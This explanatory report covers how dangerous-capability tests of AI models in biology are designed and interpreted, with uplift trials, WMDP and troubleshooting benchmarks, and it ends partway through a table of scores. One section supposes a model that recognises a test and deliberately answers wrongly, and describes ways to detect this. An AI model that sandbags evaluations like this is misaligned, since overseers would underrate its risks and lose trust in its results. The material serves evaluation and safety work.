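# Matching tests of dangerous AI capabilities to the barriers that stop attackers

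## What stops an attacker, and which kind of test fits each barrier?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests on new models and publish the results in model reports or system cards. The results help them decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. These decisions matter most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because it cannot take the weights back.

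A poor result can serve as rule-out evidence, a reason to think the model lacks the dangerous ability. A good result is harder to interpret, because a model may do well on a test and still be of little use to an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, under which developers state which results would count for or against an ability of concern and explain which threat model each test relates to.

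A threat model describes who attacks, with what resources, by what steps and to what end. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked one out for individuals, or groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic with a virus. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the education and money to try
- the share of them who could succeed in a laboratory
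- the share who would also get past practical obstacles, such as detection
- the share who would want to
- the chance that an outbreak takes hold
- the deaths that would follow

Most tests of AI models concern the second or third of these. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that AI could also affect the fourth, because access to a capable model may make an attacker more confident of success and so more willing to try.

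### Uplift and its baseline

Much of what an attacker would want to know about biology is already on the open web and in scientific journals, so an AI model that repeats it accurately changes little. Evaluators therefore look for uplift, which is how much better a person does with an AI model than with only the internet. Ackerman and colleagues added that speed also counts, so a model provides some uplift if it finds public information far faster than a search engine.

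A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with or without an AI model, so researchers running an uplift trial randomly assign people to one condition or the other and compare the groups. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI models, email and messaging for this group so that nobody could get help from a model or an expert. The other group had the same online resources plus models from three leading companies.

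The choice of baseline can change a test's conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and concludes that the new model adds an immaterial amount to biological-weapons capability. That comparison helps in deciding whether one more release would increase the risk, but it does not measure how much the new model would help someone who would otherwise have only a search engine. The difference between the two results grows as open-weight models improve. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted also said that noisy data and the role of unwritten know-how make credible baselines hard to set in biology.

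### Four barriers and four formats

A barrier is something an attacker must get past. A student doing ordinary laboratory work, such as keeping a common line of cells alive in a dish, faces a harmless example of each kind.

The student first needs to know what liquid the cells live in, how warm to keep them, and how often to move them to a fresh dish. Hong and colleagues built this information barrier into their trial by giving participants only a goal and an inventory that included materials irrelevant to the task.

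The student then runs into failures they cannot diagnose. If the liquid turns cloudy, for example, careless handling may have let bacteria in, or the bottle may have been bad from the start, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Practical skill is separate from knowledge. Someone who has read exactly how to use a pipette, a hand-held tool for moving small amounts of liquid, may still draw up an air bubble or touch the tip to the wrong surface.

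Planning is the last barrier. The cells need attention on fixed days, deliveries come late, and some tasks have to finish before others can start. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with several tasks open at once.

Each barrier calls for a different kind of test. In a December 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew one of the main distinctions, between methods that test the AI model and methods that test what people can achieve with it. The table applies that distinction to the four barriers. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and other biological material.

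| Barrier | Fitting format | Who takes the test | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Knowledge quiz: fixed questions with known answers, often multiple-choice | Model alone | The model can supply facts that an attacker may lack | Whether the internet supplies them just as well, and whether a person could act on them |
| Undiagnosed failures | Troubleshooting task: an account of a failed or flawed procedure, with the question of what went wrong or how to fix it | Model alone | The model can find a fault from a good description | Whether a novice would notice the failure, describe it properly and manage the repair |
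| Lack of practical skill | Uplift trial in a wet lab | People with the model, against people with only the internet | People get further at the bench when they have the model | Whether the gain carries over to harder work, other people or a longer effort |
| Poor planning | Agentic task: many steps that the model carries out itself, using software tools and checking its own work | Model alone | The model can carry a long piece of work through | Whether it could do so where steps need hands, materials or secrecy |

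Tests and barriers do not pair up as neatly in practice as they do in a table. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study that used quiz questions and computer-based agentic tasks, formats meant for testing a model alone, to test novices working with a model. A wet-lab trial exposes participants to all four barriers at once, so the overall success rate does not show which barrier stopped those who failed.

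The table's last column describes a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is used to judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that its chemistry quiz is multiple-choice and that a higher score does not by itself show that the model could help with a real chemical weapon. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that multiple-choice tests in general provide a list of options, which an attacker does not have.

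Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a real risk look small. Ackerman and colleagues imagined a model that gets only a quarter of the questions in a set right, but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task.

Given the gap between written tests and real work, Ho and Berg (2025) argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, whereas a good score is highly ambiguous. But a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators got the model's best work out of it. McCaslin and colleagues warned that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to draw out its abilities.

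### Why "skill" is more than one barrier

Practical skill is the hardest of the four barriers to define, because people use the term for several things. Sociologists of science distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down in a recipe or a journal article, from tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. Revill and Jefferson called tacit knowledge a "somewhat slippery concept" in 2014, and it still is. It covers everything from a steady hand to an expert's hunch about why an experiment failed.

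Three kinds need separating, and Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, set them out in October 2026:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down but rarely does, such as the look of a dish of cells that will be dead by tomorrow.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the hands: the pressure of a thumb on a pipette, or the habit of never reaching across an open bottle.
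- *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know a part of the work and have learned to fit the parts together.

An AI model can put weak tacit knowledge into words, so a written troubleshooting task can test for it. Somatic knowledge comes with practice. A model may suggest exercises or comment on a photograph, but only a trial with people working in a lab can show whether that helps. Neither format tests communal knowledge, and the trial by Hong and colleagues didn't test it either, because its participants worked alone.

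Test suites do not always separate the kinds of knowledge. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) groups formal and tacit knowledge under one heading and lists only question-based tests there, though it describes tacit knowledge as important for carrying out laboratory work. Such tests can measure the weak kind of tacit knowledge, but they give almost no information about hands-on skill.

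Skills also differ in how long they take to learn. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time, or to spot common problems such as contamination, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new equipment takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. Spotting common problems and diagnosing undocumented failures belong to the troubleshooting barrier as much as to skill, so the two barriers overlap.

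Researchers disagree about how much missing knowledge holds novices back. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives false reassurance. When evaluators choose a test, the kind of knowledge an attacker lacks matters more than the amount. "Lack of skill" in a threat model is too vague to determine whether a written task, a bench trial or neither would detect a change.

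### What the match is worth, in numbers

A small calculation with invented figures shows what goes wrong when the test and the barrier do not match. Suppose an attacker has to get past all four barriers, with a chance of 0.9 for information, 0.3 for diagnosing failures, 0.2 for practical skill and 0.5 for planning. The chance of success is the product:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.027

That is about one in 37. If an AI model gives the attacker perfect information, the first figure rises to 1 and the product to 0.030, a gain of one ninth. A different model that adds no information but doubles the chance of diagnosing failures, from 0.3 to 0.6, doubles the product to 0.054. The first model would seem more dangerous on a knowledge quiz, although the second helps the attacker more.

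Removing a single barrier multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most one divided by the current chance of getting past that barrier. The maximum is about 1.1 times for information, 2 for planning, 3.3 for diagnosing failures and 5 for practical skill, so practical skill is this attacker's bottleneck, the barrier that currently limits success most. Gains on separate barriers also multiply. Righetti reports that many of the experts interviewed for the threat model thought of defence as layers of Swiss cheese, in which no single layer stops every attempt and removing two can do much more than removing one.

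The arithmetic rests on two assumptions. One is that the barriers are independent, so passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. But someone who is good at diagnosing failures has probably spent time in the lab and has decent manual skills too. At the extreme, if everyone who passes the hardest barrier also passes the other three, the chance of success is 0.2, more than seven times the product of the four probabilities. A capable AI model may also lower several barriers together, in which case it makes little sense to change one probability and hold the rest fixed.

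The other assumption is that the attacker must pass every barrier and gets one try at each. Five independent attempts at the practical step would raise the chance of passing it from 0.2 to 0.67, and the whole product to 0.091. Diagnosing failures, still at 0.3, would then be the bottleneck. But attempts are independent only if something changes between them, and a person who cannot tell what went wrong may make the same mistake five times, so how much retries help depends on the ability to troubleshoot. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts within their eight weeks. Actual attackers may give up sooner. Righetti estimated that of those who put in one month of work on such a plot, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year.

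Substitution also breaks the second assumption, because an attacker who lacks a skill may find a route that does not need it. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, described this as "de-skilling" and noted that several standard genetic engineering techniques once limited to specialists had come within reach of undergraduates. Tucker also stressed that de-skilling had reached only a few steps of a long process. Where a substitute exists, an attacker's chance of getting past the barrier is the chance of succeeding by the easiest route, so a test of the harder route overstates the protection.

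### Different attackers, different bottlenecks

The four figures are for one imaginary attacker and would differ for another. Righetti estimated that, given the equipment and no police interference, people with a doctorate in laboratory biology have roughly a 20% chance of making a known virus, compared with 1% for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.1% for everyone else. These estimates are judgments based on little evidence. They rise to 40%, 11% and 1% in a scenario where AI models coach people through laboratory work. The chance doubles for the biologists but grows elevenfold for the science and engineering graduates, who outnumber the biologists by more than a hundred to one.

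A novice may lack everything an attack requires, including the judgment to recognise wrong advice. Help with common failures could matter a lot to a novice, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* identifies expert-level troubleshooting as a significant gain for attackers of low to moderate skill. A trained biologist can already pipette and recognise a contaminated dish. An easy troubleshooting task doesn't measure how much an AI model would help that person, whose bottleneck may be an unfamiliar failure or organising months of work outside a normal institution.

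A state team with trained staff, money and documents can still fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, recounts how a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received full protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon and then needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon had to work alongside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, write that each stage of a weapons programme, from research to large-scale production, needs different people in different teams.

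Some developers write this difference into their rules. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* separates the spread of medium-impact weapons to people of low and moderate skill from the spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled people. These two risks need different evidence. An eight-week trial of beginners working alone, like the one Hong and colleagues ran, fits the less skilled group. It could not detect the kind of help that Stepnogorsk lacked, because no participant had a factory to adapt or a team to coordinate.

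## What does a knowledge quiz show about the information barrier?

Once experts have written a knowledge quiz, a program can give it to any model and mark the answers. The best-known quiz on weapons-related knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The version now in general use has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

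### How WMDP works

Li and colleagues used threat models for each of the three fields to decide what an attacker might need to know at each stage. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

Publishing a quiz on this subject could spread dangerous knowledge, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the most hazardous kind, such as research that comes before it or components that go into it. This is why the quiz's name contains the word "proxy". Experts removed questions they considered sensitive, two more experts checked every remaining biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against United States export controls.

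Li and colleagues used the 122 biology questions that the experts removed to test whether the public questions were a valid proxy. They gave the removed questions to two openly available models, and each model scored about as well on them as on the public questions. The scores on the two sets remained similar after the researchers stripped hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge, though it comes from only two models.

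The quiz was designed both to measure what models know and to help with unlearning, which means changing a model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers need a test to see whether that knowledge is gone. On an early version of WMDP, Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. The same model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

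Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions read like a science quiz, and suggested that the benchmark's focus on unlearning may be why. To test unlearning, a question only has to detect whether a fact is present in the model. Li and colleagues did not design the questions to measure practical laboratory skill.

A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right, and there are two ways to collect its answers. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, which produces an answer to every question. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version for evaluators, has the model write out a letter. A model that refuses gets no credit for that question, even if it could have answered correctly.

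Guessing inflates the scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

A score of 65.5% then corresponds to knowing 54% of the answers. The real figure may be lower, because models can do better than random without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. If a model uses that trick on the questions it doesn't know, and the trick works equally well on them, a score of 65.5% corresponds to knowing only 36%. The researchers also dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273.

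### Questions that only a few specialists can answer

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, describes World-Class Bio as an open-response test of niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world hold. A question can have up to five parts. The test offers no answer options, so a model cannot score by picking the longest option.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model scored 68% in mid-2026, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. It also beat every human expert tested on each of SecureBio's four knowledge quizzes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026 improved slightly on some of the quizzes but scored lower than its predecessor on World-Class Bio.

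The two quizzes have nearly opposite weaknesses as measures of the information barrier. WMDP covers subjects that matter to an attacker, but many of its answers are easy to find. Li and colleagues chose some of its biology topics partly because a person with little skill could easily find the information online, which made the questions safe to publish. The answers in World-Class Bio are much harder to look up, so a model that gets them right may provide information that the internet doesn't. But rare facts can be useless in an attack. Someone trying to make a well-studied virus needs common knowledge of that virus far more than specialist details from an unrelated field.

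### Saturation

Most of the older quizzes are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer separate them or rule anything out. In June 2025, Ho and Berg traced how this happened, using scores that Justen (2025) and Dev and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a research institute, had gathered from many models. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on published multiple-choice biology tests. Two years later, they scored clearly above the experts on most of them, and Ho and Berg judged WMDP largely saturated. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, a written troubleshooting test on which the best model at the time scored 43.8%.

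Small models now do well too. *BioEVAL* (2026) tested models on doctoral-level bioengineering questions. GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model small enough to run on local hardware, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, not far behind several leading models. The study also compared models' explanations of their choices with explanations by experts. These were often only moderately similar, even for models that chose well. This doesn't prove that the models were right for the wrong reasons, since different wording can express the same reasoning, but correct answers don't prove understanding either.

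The overall score on a saturated quiz can hide a few questions that are still useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for them with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

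where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question gives about ability is *a*² × P × (1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of getting it right. For the same *a*, a question that a model has a 98% chance of answering gives about one thirteenth as much information.

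Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in the biology tests no longer give useful information. Harder tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks. As of August 2026, a company could still learn something from written tests if it reported results on the hard questions separately, because an average over all the questions would mostly reflect the easy ones.

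Old quizzes are still in use. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on WMDP. Ho and Berg suggested two reasons for keeping such tests: reusing one takes less work than writing a new one, and a public test allows comparisons between companies' models.

### What a low score can rule out

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The attacker may also have the same facts from the internet, or be stuck on something other than information.

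Failing a knowledge quiz is stronger evidence than passing one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model could give an attacker serious help. Suppose also that 95% of models that could give such help would pass the quiz, as would 60% of models that couldn't. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 11%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 61%. Once harmless models also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 50%, and hardly any model fails.

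Anthropic reached roughly this position in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to Ho and Berg, the company wrote that it had clearly ruled out serious risks from biological and other weapons for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company based its judgment on other kinds of tests as well as quizzes.

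A low score is much weaker evidence of safety if a capable model might fail for reasons other than lack of knowledge. In the example above, a model that could help an attacker fails the quiz 5% of the time. If careless testing raised that to 30%, with everything else the same, a failed quiz would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 43%.

The most ordinary cause is poor elicitation, a weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities, which McCaslin and colleagues warned about. Li and colleagues noted that models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so they used a standard format. This makes scores comparable, but the format may not be the best one for a particular model.

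Refusals are another cause. Suppose a model refuses half the questions and answers 80% of the others correctly. It scores 40% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. SecureBio left refusals out of its GPT-6.2 Astra scores, and noted that the results therefore don't describe the help users can get when all of OpenAI's safeguards are on. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because a model may refuse the most hazardous questions, making the remaining ones unrepresentative. A better solution is to test a version of the model that was not trained to refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio such versions of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

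A model could also underperform on purpose by recognising a test and choosing wrong answers. If it chose too many, its score could fall well below chance. Someone guessing blindly on WMDP's 408 four-option chemistry questions would get about 102 right, and fewer than 85 only about one time in forty. A score well below 85 would suggest that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. This check would miss a model that deliberately got a believable middling score.

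Evaluators can look inside the model instead. To test whether their unlearning method had removed the knowledge or only hidden it, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or linear probe, to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance. The same check could help with a model suspected of holding back, although a simple probe may miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

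Even a well-run test describes the model only as it was when tested. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not stop someone with an open-weight model from teaching it the hazardous material again. A user can also supply facts that the model could not recall during the quiz by pasting in a scientific article or connecting it to a search engine. A low score therefore rules out less for a model that people can modify freely than for one that the developer keeps on its own servers.

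### Does the model's knowledge reach the user?

An attacker benefits from a model's knowledge only if they can ask useful questions and recognise good answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this step in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by giving biology tests to people as well as models.

The researchers recruited two groups of novices. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology took the written tests over two months, working with AI models on one task and without them on the next. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the longer computer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models. Everyone could search the internet, but anyone working without models had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. Those with models could consult several, including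 OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers.

The study used eight sets of tasks:

| Test | Subject | Form of answer | Tasks | Longest time per task | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | Select all correct statements | 60 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | Select all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
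| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | Select all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills in biology | Choose one option | 28 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| World-Class Bio | Highly specialised biology | Short written answer | 20 | 6 hours | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions at the edge of expert knowledge | Short written answer | 18 | 4 hours | 1 |
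| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming for biology | Multi-step computer work | 3 | 5 hours | 15 |
| Long-Form Virology | Design problem in virology | Multi-step computer work | 1, in six parts | 13 hours | 15 |

Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight tests. They scored 41.3% against 10.4% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and 27.7% against 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. These scores are low partly because a person must judge every statement in a question correctly to get it right. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right once in 16 tries, and one with ten statements once in 1,024.

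Zhang and colleagues estimate that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Their headline result is higher, with novices who had models 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, they report that interval as one for an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The estimated rise in accuracy increases the odds roughly four times. The uplift is large by either measure, but novices with models still got most of the questions wrong.

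Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the experts scored 31.0%, ten points below the novices. The experts could use the internet but no AI models, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend an hour and a half. The comparison therefore shows that novices with a model and plenty of time can outscore experts who have much less time, but not whether they would do so under equal time limits.

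Long-Form Virology, the exception among the eight tests, bears most directly on the information barrier. All participants received the scientific paper on which the task was based and had up to two hours to study it before starting. Those without models then scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper meant participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding and condensing information, which helped less once everyone had the right document. But this is one task with 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

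Several other features of the study limit how far its results generalize. All the data for six of the eight sets came from the ten people who took the written tests. Some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than an ordinary novice would. Everyone knew whether they were working with AI, which may have affected their effort. By late 2026, the models in the study were well behind the best available.

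### The gap between the model and its user

On most of the tests with scores for both, the best model working alone outscored novices who had models to help them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Part of the gap comes from comparing against the best model, which is known only after the answers are marked. A novice with half a dozen models to choose from cannot tell in advance which to trust. But the participants also made poor use of the models' answers. About 83% tried to verify the models' output and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed, yet Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking doesn't help a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and it may lead them to reject a correct one.

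The participants also didn't know when they were wrong. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. A wrong answer on a quiz loses a mark, but someone acting on that answer would discover the error much later, if at all.

A quiz given only to a model can therefore overstate how much the model would help a novice. The size of the overstatement varies from test to test, so evaluators cannot correct for it by taking a fixed percentage off the model's score. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, there was no gap between the assisted novices and the average model.

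A model's solo score can also understate what its users can achieve, which matters for rule-out evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1% and the models averaged 10.7%. People who ask follow-up questions, compare several models and search the web can sometimes do better than any of the models did in a single attempt. The evidence is thin, because the set had only 18 questions and a few participants came across some of them online, but it is enough to show that a solo score is not a firm upper limit.

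It would also be unwise to count the gap as a safeguard. A novice who copied the best model's answers would match its score, and people may learn to rely on models more as the models improve. The models' own restrictions do not seem to explain much of the gap, since 89.6% of participants with access gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. That figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, so it may miss refusals they did not mention.

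Measuring the gap directly is not especially expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for the written tests. At that rate, having two people attempt all 60 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, with the full hour and a half per question, would cost about $5,000 in wages, or one-fortieth of what it cost to write the WMDP questions.

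## Can a written test measure the ability to fix a failed experiment?

Someone whose experiment has failed has to work back from a result that looks wrong to a cause they cannot see, whereas a knowledge quiz starts from a clear question. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that this ability is hard to test because people in a laboratory often have to interpret ambiguous results, frequently by eye, and draw on know-how they picked up in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than from textbooks.

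### One dying cell culture, two questions

A student trying to keep a common line of cells alive in a dish adds an enzyme to loosen them from the plastic before moving them to a fresh dish. A recall question might be how long the enzyme can stay on before it harms the cells. The answer, which is in any manual, is a few minutes.

A troubleshooting task on the same subject would describe a failure and ask what is going wrong. For example, a student's cells die within two days of every move, and the liquid in the dishes stays clear. Dishes that the student has not moved are healthy, although they stand on the same shelf and get liquid from the same bottle.

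Four causes are plausible at the start: bacteria, a spoiled bottle of liquid, an incubator that runs too hot, and rough treatment during the move, such as leaving the enzyme on too long. Bacteria usually turn the liquid cloudy. A bad bottle or a hot incubator would harm the unmoved dishes too. The table illustrates this reasoning with invented numbers. Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of those products for all four causes.

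| Possible cause | How likely it seemed at first | Chance of these observations if it is the cause | How likely it seems now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 40% | 5% | 9% |
| Spoiled liquid | 20% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Incubator too hot | 20% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Rough treatment during the move | 20% | 90% | 82% |

The solver still needs to recall facts, because someone who has never heard that the enzyme harms cells would not suspect the enzyme. But the solver also has to think of possible causes and weigh each against the evidence, which the recall question does not test.

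In a real lab, much of the evidence is visual. The student might see through a microscope that the cells have become round and are floating loose. The same sight is normal shortly after the cells are moved but a bad sign a day later.

### Planting errors in protocols

The simplest way to write a troubleshooting task is to take a procedure that works and add an error. ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 collection of biology research tasks called LAB-Bench, does this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question introduces a glaring error into a common published protocol, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. For the student's cells, the question writer might change five minutes with the enzyme to fifty and report that the cells died.

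BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) also plants errors in laboratory protocols, and it seems to be much harder than ProtocolQA. The AI Frontiers commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives average expert scores of 38% on BioLP-bench and 79% on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench and its o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, both close behind the experts.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original ProtocolQA's multiple-choice format as a concession to make marking easier. It replaces that test with ProtocolQA2, which has 125 tasks built on longer and more complex protocols, some from experts' own unpublished work. The experts changed a detail, such as the temperature of one step, so that the procedure would clearly fail. In some tasks the model receives the whole protocol as a document and has to locate the error.

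Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on its predecessor in every family of tasks that the two share. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to free-text answers and more realistic settings, but they acknowledge that LABBench2 still leaves out bench work, unclear goals and the repeated attempts over days or weeks that real research takes.

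### Writing questions from experience

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many of which came from niche practical problems in the question writers' own experiments. According to AI Frontiers, 57 virologists helped develop the test and aimed for questions that would be hard to answer with a search engine. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements, from which the solver has to pick all the true ones.

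The VCT's subject matter is a compromise, as WMDP's was. SecureBio says the test focuses on virology methods that could serve both legitimate and harmful work, and leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. A VCT score is therefore evidence about skills close to those an attacker would need.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid published protocols. Scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had personally used in the lab. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to substantially change several steps. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each with a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying it out and a description of the resulting failure. After independent experts reviewed the material, the benchmark contained 52 protocols and 156 questions.

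These errors are still invented, although by people with direct experience of the procedures. Benchling, a company that sells software to laboratories, drew on real experiments for BenchBench-Protocol in 2026. As its president describes in Singhal, *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling worked with scientists to study thousands of experiments and find the changes that researchers had made to get a protocol working. They had several experts review those changes, then turned them into tasks.

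Claude Opus 5 scored highest on BenchBench-Protocol with 59.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 with 47.1% and the open-weight Kimi K3 with 45.7%. Singhal's announcement gives no score for human experts, so it is hard to tell how good 59.2% is. Benchling also has a commercial interest because it offers to help companies evaluate and improve AI for laboratory work.

OpenAI has a similar private test, Labwork Bench, in which models connect changes in real protocols with their experimental outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 63.2% for a model with extra training in biology and 55.8% for GPT-5.5, the general model it came from. The specialised model also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every other biological risk test in the card except the virology troubleshooting questions, so skill at diagnosing one kind of experiment doesn't automatically carry over to another. OpenAI had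 expected some weakness on those questions because the model had no specific training in virology.

### How models compare with experts

Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review. Götting and colleagues reported in April 2025, when they presented the test, that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of these experts. AI Frontiers reported that GPT-4o, a model from a year earlier, had beaten 53% of them.

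Scores have kept rising since then. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% that summer. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about 61%, nearly three times the experts' average.

Models may get such scores by exploiting clues in the wording, as they can on WMDP. SecureBio wrote a second version of the VCT that is more resistant to shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on that version. The clues removed from the first version therefore explain little of the model's score on it.

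The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports the model's scores on the VCT, on a free-text version of ProtocolQA, on TroubleshootingBench and on a private quiz on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI wrote the private quiz with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. For each test, OpenAI sets a threshold based on how well experts do.

The model refused many questions, so OpenAI reports one score that gives refusals no credit and another that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The scores in the column that leaves out refusals can be calculated from those two.

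| Test | Form of answer | Threshold from experts | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 60% | 63.1% |
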